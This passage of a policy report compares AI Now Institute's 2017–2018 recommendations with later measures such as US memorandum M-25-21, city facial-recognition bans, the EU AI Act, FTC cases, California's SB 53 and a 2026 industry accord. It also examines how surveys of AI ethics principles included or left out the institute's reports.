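AI Now had published a framework with the same name a year earlier. The shared name suggests influence, but without a citation, the only evidence is the resemblance between the two. The Canadian version omits the public comment period that AI Now thought essential, in which people could respond to each assessment before the department went ahead. Like AI Now's version, it relies on the department to assess its own system.

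American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements.

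None of these rules forbids a system for being secret or hard to understand. But the memorandum comes fairly close to the 2017 recommendation, because AI Now counted unreviewed systems as black boxes and the memorandum requires agencies to drop high-impact systems they haven't assessed. The main difference is that AI Now wanted public auditing and review, whereas the memorandum largely lets an agency assess itself and allows its chief AI officer to waive individual requirements. The Biden administration's 2024 version also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The 2025 memorandum has no separate duty to do so, although it is hard to appeal a decision without knowing how the agency made it.

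A 2019 Idaho law requires the risk scores that courts use before trial to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. It lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores and bars vendors from using trade secrecy to stop them. This is almost exactly what AI Now wanted from vendors in 2018, and a similar rule would have given the Houston teachers what they asked for. But the law covers only pretrial tools in a small state, and again its only link to AI Now is that it resembles the recommendation.

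### Facial and affect recognition

San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in May 2019, five months after AI Now's third report. Boston and Portland, Oregon, did the same in 2020, and Portland also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

These bans are stricter than the regulation AI Now recommended, and they suggest that an elected council might exercise a community's right to refuse. New Orleans banned police use in 2020, but its council allowed it again for violent crime in 2022.

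AI Now probably played only a small part in the bans. Whittaker and colleagues noted in 2018 that several municipalities and a transit system had already passed ordinances on surveillance technology, and the ACLU had been campaigning for such laws for years. The timing of the bans is at most weak evidence that AI Now influenced them.

The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a private apartment complex in Brooklyn, planned to install facial recognition at the entrance. Two tenants testified before the New York task force in May 2019, its members met the tenants' association in June, and the landlord dropped the plan that November. This was the result AI Now wanted, but the tenants did not have the right it wanted them to have, so a landlord who cared less about publicity could presumably have gone ahead.

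The strongest measure on affect recognition is the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. Under these rules, a call centre may monitor its customers' emotions but not its employees'.

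The 2018 report raised concerns about the use of affect recognition in hiring, insurance, education and policing. The ban in the EU's AI Act covers hiring and education. Insurers and police may still use the technology, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban wouldn't cover software that assesses patients' pain, one of the uses AI Now wanted banned in 2019.

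The Act comes closer to regulating facial recognition than to banning it. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. These rules resemble the national laws with clear limits that AI Now demanded, but European privacy groups ran their own campaigns, so the resemblance may not be due to AI Now.

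### Sector regulators or one general law?

The EU's AI Act is also a single law covering nearly every sector, an approach AI Now advised against in 2018, when it asked for sector regulators instead.

The contrast is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the Act sorts systems largely by use, with separate entries for education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Financial supervisors also keep much of the responsibility for banks. But the makers of an exam-marking system and a border-control system face the same basic duties on data, documentation and human oversight. Someone has to write standards that make sense for both, so AI Now's doubt about general standards still seems reasonable.

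General-purpose models are a bigger problem for the institute's position. In 2018 a company usually built a system for one job, so a regulator for that field could examine it. The New York City Public Advocate points out that generative AI doesn't need training for each task. A health regulator can test how well a chatbot gives medical advice, but it's badly placed to judge the underlying model, which also writes software and answers legal questions. The EU put a central AI Office in charge of supervising these models. Some general body seems necessary, though it could work alongside the sector regulators AI Now wanted.

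The United States has no comparable general law, and it hasn't followed AI Now's plan either. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force. Neither official runs a regulator for health, education or welfare.

### Truth in advertising

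AI Now had its best access to power at the FTC, the main federal agency that polices advertising. In November 2021 Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, appointed Whittaker, Kak and West as advisers on AI.

The FTC brought its best-known group of AI cases in September 2024, under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. This is the kind of case AI Now had in mind. It counts as participation, though all three advisers had left the commission before the 2024 cases, and the FTC had policed false advertising for decades without their help.

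The commission has largely kept to the policy since the change of government. In April 2025, under its new Republican leadership, it acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company claimed the tool was 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text.

The commission has clearly reversed itself once, in December 2025, when it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The complaint was about what customers might do with the product, not about Rytr exaggerating how well it worked, so the reversal has little effect on what AI Now recommended. But it suggests the commission has become less willing to hold AI companies responsible for how people use their products.

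### Whistleblowers and outside auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

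SB 53 only partly matches the fifth recommendation in AI Now's 2018 report. It protects a safety researcher who finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon much better than it protects the workers AI Now had in mind, such as the Google employees who protested in 2018. It gives engineers no right to refuse military work or to know what a project is for, and it does nothing for union organisers.

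The newest commitment comes from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
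2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. As of 5 December, none of these deadlines has passed.

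The promise resembles the 2018 demand for independent audits and for governance beyond ethics guidelines, but it is voluntary. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. AI Now had asked for experts who could publish what they found, whereas the accord's auditors report to a board committee. The accord's controls are mainly for dangerous capabilities and for models that break into systems, so an auditor could approve all of them without checking whether a model treats job applicants fairly. The four layers also don't include a board seat for ordinary employees.

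| Recommendation | Nearest measure | Evidence of AI Now's influence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using black boxes, or open them to review (2017) | New York task force | Participation | Binding rules; the task force only advised |
| | Canada's directive | Resemblance | Public comment before use |
| | US memorandum M-25-21 | Resemblance | Public auditing; agencies can waive requirements |
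| Waive trade secrecy (2018) | Idaho's law on pretrial risk scores | Resemblance | Any other kind of system |
| Regulate facial recognition (2018) | US city bans | Resemblance | A national law |
| Regulate affect recognition (2018) | EU ban at work and in schools | Resemblance | A ban for insurers and police |
| Regulate sector by sector (2018) | Use categories in the EU AI Act | Resemblance | Standards written for each sector |
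| Apply truth-in-advertising law (2018) | FTC cases | Participation | Proof that the advisers shaped the cases |
| Protect whistleblowers and objectors (2018) | California's SB 53 | Resemblance | Cover for objectors and organisers |
| Allow independent audits (2018) | Six-company accord | Resemblance | Legal force, published findings, employees on boards |

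## Do surveys of AI principles count the reports?

Surveys of AI principles differ on whether they include AI Now's three reports. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, January 2020) maps 36 documents and includes none of the reports, citing the 2018 one as an example of what it left out. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) counts all three among the 21 major guidelines it reviews, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) includes all three in its list of 84.

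The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Fjeld and colleagues wanted texts that set out principles for AI in general. Hagendorff looked for broad coverage of ethical issues, and Jobin and colleagues required only that a text express a moral preference for some course of action. The choice of definition affects the results, because AI Now wrote about a few subjects, such as the low-paid work behind AI, that hardly any other guideline covered.

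### Why Fjeld and colleagues left the reports out

Fjeld and her colleagues at Harvard wanted to compare principles documents side by side. They found 47 principles in the 36 documents and grouped them into eight themes, such as privacy and accountability. They would include the recommendations section of a longer report if the section qualified by itself, so length alone doesn't explain why they left out AI Now's reports.

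Two of their footnotes explain the exclusion. One cites the 2018 report as an example of a text tied to a particular year, and the other cites it as an example of a report whose recommendations don't advance a set of principles.

The point about the year is fair for the body of the report, which largely reviews the scandals of 2018, but less so for the recommendations. A reader can understand why a vendor should waive trade secrecy without knowing what happened that year. Still, the institute changed its list every year, and it isn't obvious which version a survey should treat as the institute's principles.

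The better reason for leaving the reports out is that most of AI Now's recommendations are closer to instructions for particular groups, such as "fund more litigation" for people with money, than to standards for anyone's system, such as "AI systems should be fair."

An earlier draft of the map had 32 documents. Hilligoss (2019) announced that draft in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* but didn't name the documents, so the announcement doesn't show whether Fjeld and colleagues included AI Now and later dropped it. Hilligoss described principles as guidelines for how people should build and use AI, a definition broad enough to cover most of what AI Now recommended.

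### Comparing the 2018 recommendations with the 47 principles

One way to test the exclusion is to look for each of the ten 2018 recommendations among the 47 principles. The coding below is this report's own, not a finding by Fjeld and colleagues. A match is clear if the principles cover a recommendation's main demand, and partial if they cover only some of it.

| 2018 recommendation | Closest principles | Match |
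|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI sector by sector | New regulations; monitoring body | Clear |
| Regulate facial and affect recognition | New regulations; consent | Clear |
| Put employees on boards and allow outside audits | Evaluation and auditing | Partial: nothing on board seats |
| Waive trade secrecy in public contracts | Open government procurement; evaluation and auditing | Clear |
| Protect objectors, whistleblowers and organisers | | None |
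| Apply truth-in-advertising law | | None |
| End exclusion and unequal pay at technology companies | Inclusiveness in design | Partial: nothing on pay |
| Account for the full supply chain | Environmental responsibility; representative and high-quality data | Partial: nothing on hidden labour |
| Fund litigation, organising and participation | Remedy for automated decisions | Partial: nothing on organising |
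| Broaden university AI programmes | | None |

Three recommendations clearly match a principle, four partly match one and three match none. Another coder could classify some of these differently. A more generous coder might put truth in advertising under accuracy, for instance, although that principle is about whether a system gets things right, and a seller can lie about an accurate system.

The gaps mostly concern workers and power inside companies. Fjeld and colleagues list principles for how an AI system should affect people, but none for what an employer owes an engineer who refuses to build it.

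The matches fall under accountability, fairness, privacy and transparency, the four most common of the map's eight themes. Each appears in at least 94% of the documents, according to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). Adding the 2018 report would therefore have changed the headline figures very little. Safety and security would have fallen from 81% of the documents (29 of 36) to 78%. The addition might have had a larger effect on the categories, because Fjeld and colleagues drew them from the documents they had chosen. Protection for workers, for example, might have become a 48th principle.

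The exclusion fits their own rule for the report as a whole, but it is harder to defend for the recommendations section. Seven of the ten recommendations match at least in part, and several of the 47 principles are themselves demands on governments, such as the one calling for new regulations. The map also includes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Obama White House's 2016 report, whose recommendations are largely instructions to federal agencies. If those count as a set of principles, AI Now's probably should too. The 2017 list might have been an even stronger candidate than the 2018 one, because so much of it is about testing, auditing and data.

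### What Hagendorff found by including them

Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, searched Google and several academic databases for AI guidelines. He rejected documents more than five years old, most documents about a single country, most company policies and anything that dealt with only one aspect of AI. He chose texts that seemed intended to cover AI ethics comprehensively, in whatever detail. He checked each text for 22 issues and counted an issue only if it got at least a paragraph, except in very short guidelines.

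Hagendorff added AI Now's 2019 report to the published version (Hagendorff, 2020), bringing the total to 22 guidelines. AI Now supplied four of them, more than any other organisation. In order of publication, its reports covered 13, 9, 12 and 13 of the issues on his list. Guidelines from science averaged 10.8 and those from industry 9.1.

His labels suggest that he and Fjeld might not disagree much about what sort of text the reports are. He describes most of the other guidelines as principles or codes, but AI Now's reports as statements on the "social implications of AI". He still included them, so his survey covers both a 75-word list from Microsoft and AI Now's 2018 report, which has more than 25,000 words.

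Including them affected his findings. In the preprint, the 2018 report was the only guideline to cover what he calls hidden costs: labelling data, clickwork (small paid tasks online), content moderation, energy and resources. It was also one of only two to cover whistleblower protection, along with the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of guidelines from the IEEE. In the published version, two guidelines cover hidden costs and three cover whistleblower protection, presumably because he added the 2019 AI Now report, the only new document.

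If Hagendorff had followed Fjeld's rule, he would have reported in his preprint that no major guideline mentioned hidden costs. That would have been true of principles documents in the narrow sense, but misleading about the debate on AI ethics, in which AI Now was prominent. However, counting each annual report separately can make one institute's interests look like a small trend. Readers may assume that the two guidelines on hidden costs came from two organisations, when they probably came from one.

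The reports also raised the share of women among the named authors he counted. In the preprint, the share was 37.1% with the AI Now reports and 31.3% without them. The three reports account for 13 of the 43 women on his list and 7 of the 73 men. The published version adds the fourth report, which raises the share to 41.7%, while the share without AI Now stays at 31.3%. These figures count each credit separately, so Crawford and Whittaker are counted more than once.

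Hagendorff connects this to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued in the 1980s that men tend to approach moral problems through an ethics of justice, based on rules and calculation, and women through an ethics of care, based on attention to relationships. He thinks most AI guidelines follow the male pattern. They treat a system as an isolated object that experts can fix, and favour values such as privacy and fairness that engineers can express mathematically. He says AI Now's reports come closest to an ethics of care because they place AI in a network of social and ecological relationships.

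The observation about the reports is right, and the supply-chain recommendation is the best evidence for it. The explanation based on gender is much weaker. AI Now was only one organisation, and it differed from the others in several ways. Its authors included social scientists and lawyers, and it worked with unions and civil liberties groups. Any of these differences might explain why it wrote about clickworkers. Much of the 2018 report also reads like an ethics of justice, with its audits, rights and legal remedies, and Whittaker and colleagues called one section "From Fairness to Justice".

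### Other lists

Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to find every guideline they could by searching collections of links, going through Google results and following citations until April 2019. AI Now supplied 3 of the 20 American documents on their list. To be included, a document had to express a moral preference for a defined course of action, a test that almost any list of recommendations would meet.

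Being on the list didn't guarantee a report much attention. Jobin and colleagues found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. They cite dozens of documents on transparency but not the 2017 report, which made AI Now's best-known demand, that public agencies stop using black-box systems. They do cite that report on data quality and the need for a more interdisciplinary workforce. They cite the 2018 report on whistleblowing and the effects of AI on jobs, but not on sustainability, even though one of its recommendations covers energy use.

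AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, lists 167 guidelines in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. The only entry from AI Now is the 2018 report, which AlgorithmWatch files under academia and classes as a recommendation rather than a voluntary commitment or a binding agreement. These classes are fairly rough, since the binding agreements include both Canada's directive on automated decisions and an outside advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved in early April. AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020 and stopped taking submissions in 2024.

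Corrêa and colleagues, a team based mainly in Brazil, collected 200 documents from AlgorithmWatch's inventory, a second database and their own searches, so their sample probably includes the 2018 report. They criticised earlier surveys for choosing documents by popularity, and argued that descriptions of the global debate should include as many viewpoints as possible. Their definition of a guideline covers recommendations and policy frameworks as well as principles.

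The categories in Corrêa and colleagues' preprint (2022) would also suit AI Now a little better than Fjeld's. One of their 17 broad principles is labour rights, which would at least partly match the recommendation on whistleblowers and organisers, although they say the main worry behind the principle is usually unemployment. The recommendation on advertising would still match none of the 17, because their principle of truthfulness is about AI systems that deceive people. Whether AI Now's demands look like principles thus depends partly on which list a coder uses.

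### What AI Now thought of ethical codes

AI Now had doubts about the kind of document these surveys collect. In its 2017 report, it called for oversight and accountability to accompany ethical codes. A year later, in a section called "Why Ethics is Not Enough", Whittaker and colleagues wrote that many organisations had rushed to adopt codes but that strong oversight had not followed.

They gave the codes some credit for giving people a shared vocabulary, teaching them about risks and setting a standard they can later use to judge a company. But a company that writes its own code is asking the public to trust it. Outsiders can compare a decision with the code afterwards, but they can't see how the company made the decision, and they can't reverse it.

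Whittaker and colleagues also objected to the codes' assumptions. They cite a review by Daniel Greene and others of prominent ethical statements on AI, which found that the statements tended to leave moral decisions to a small circle of experts. The statements also treated the technology as inevitable, so they covered how to build a system well but not whether to build it. This criticism explains a lot about AI Now's own lists, which include a right to reject facial recognition that makes sense only if not building a system is an option.

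Whittaker and colleagues cite an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, as evidence that codes don't change behaviour. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. Some participants saw the code and an instruction to consider it, while a control group did not. The code had "no observed effect" on their decisions. The researchers did find signs that news stories about engineering scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, might make people more reflective.

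The experiment measured what people said they would do in imaginary cases soon after reading a code. It didn't test a code that an employer had trained them in for years or could fire them for breaking, so it doesn't show that codes in general don't work. If anything, this fits the 2017 recommendation well. AI Now wanted ethical codes enforced, not abolished, and the experiment shows how little to expect from a code that nobody enforces. Hagendorff reached a similar view from his survey, answering "No, most often not" when he asked whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development.

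Google is the report's main example from practice. After the protests over its drone contract, the company published principles that ruled out weapons and technologies that violate human rights. Critics inside and outside Google said its censored search project for China breached these principles. Google told Congress in 2019 that it had ended the project. But in February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and nobody outside the company had the power to prevent the change.

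The obvious reply to AI Now is that principles can help legislators write laws. A decade of statements on transparency and human oversight gives them terms that companies have already accepted in public. Corrêa and colleagues note that Fjeld's team called such principles a "proto-constitutional discourse", meaning an early stage in making firmer rules. The best example is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its preamble refers to the seven principles in ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. No law discussed earlier cites AI Now's recommendations in this way.

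Whittaker and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They quote the scholar Ben Wagner, who thought that governments and companies turned to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option when they were unable or unwilling to regulate. Codes could then delay the laws they were supposed to prepare for. Codes can do either, and which they do probably depends a lot on who writes them. The European group worked for an institution that could propose legislation and intended to. A company drafting its own principles has no such power and often has good reason not to want new laws.
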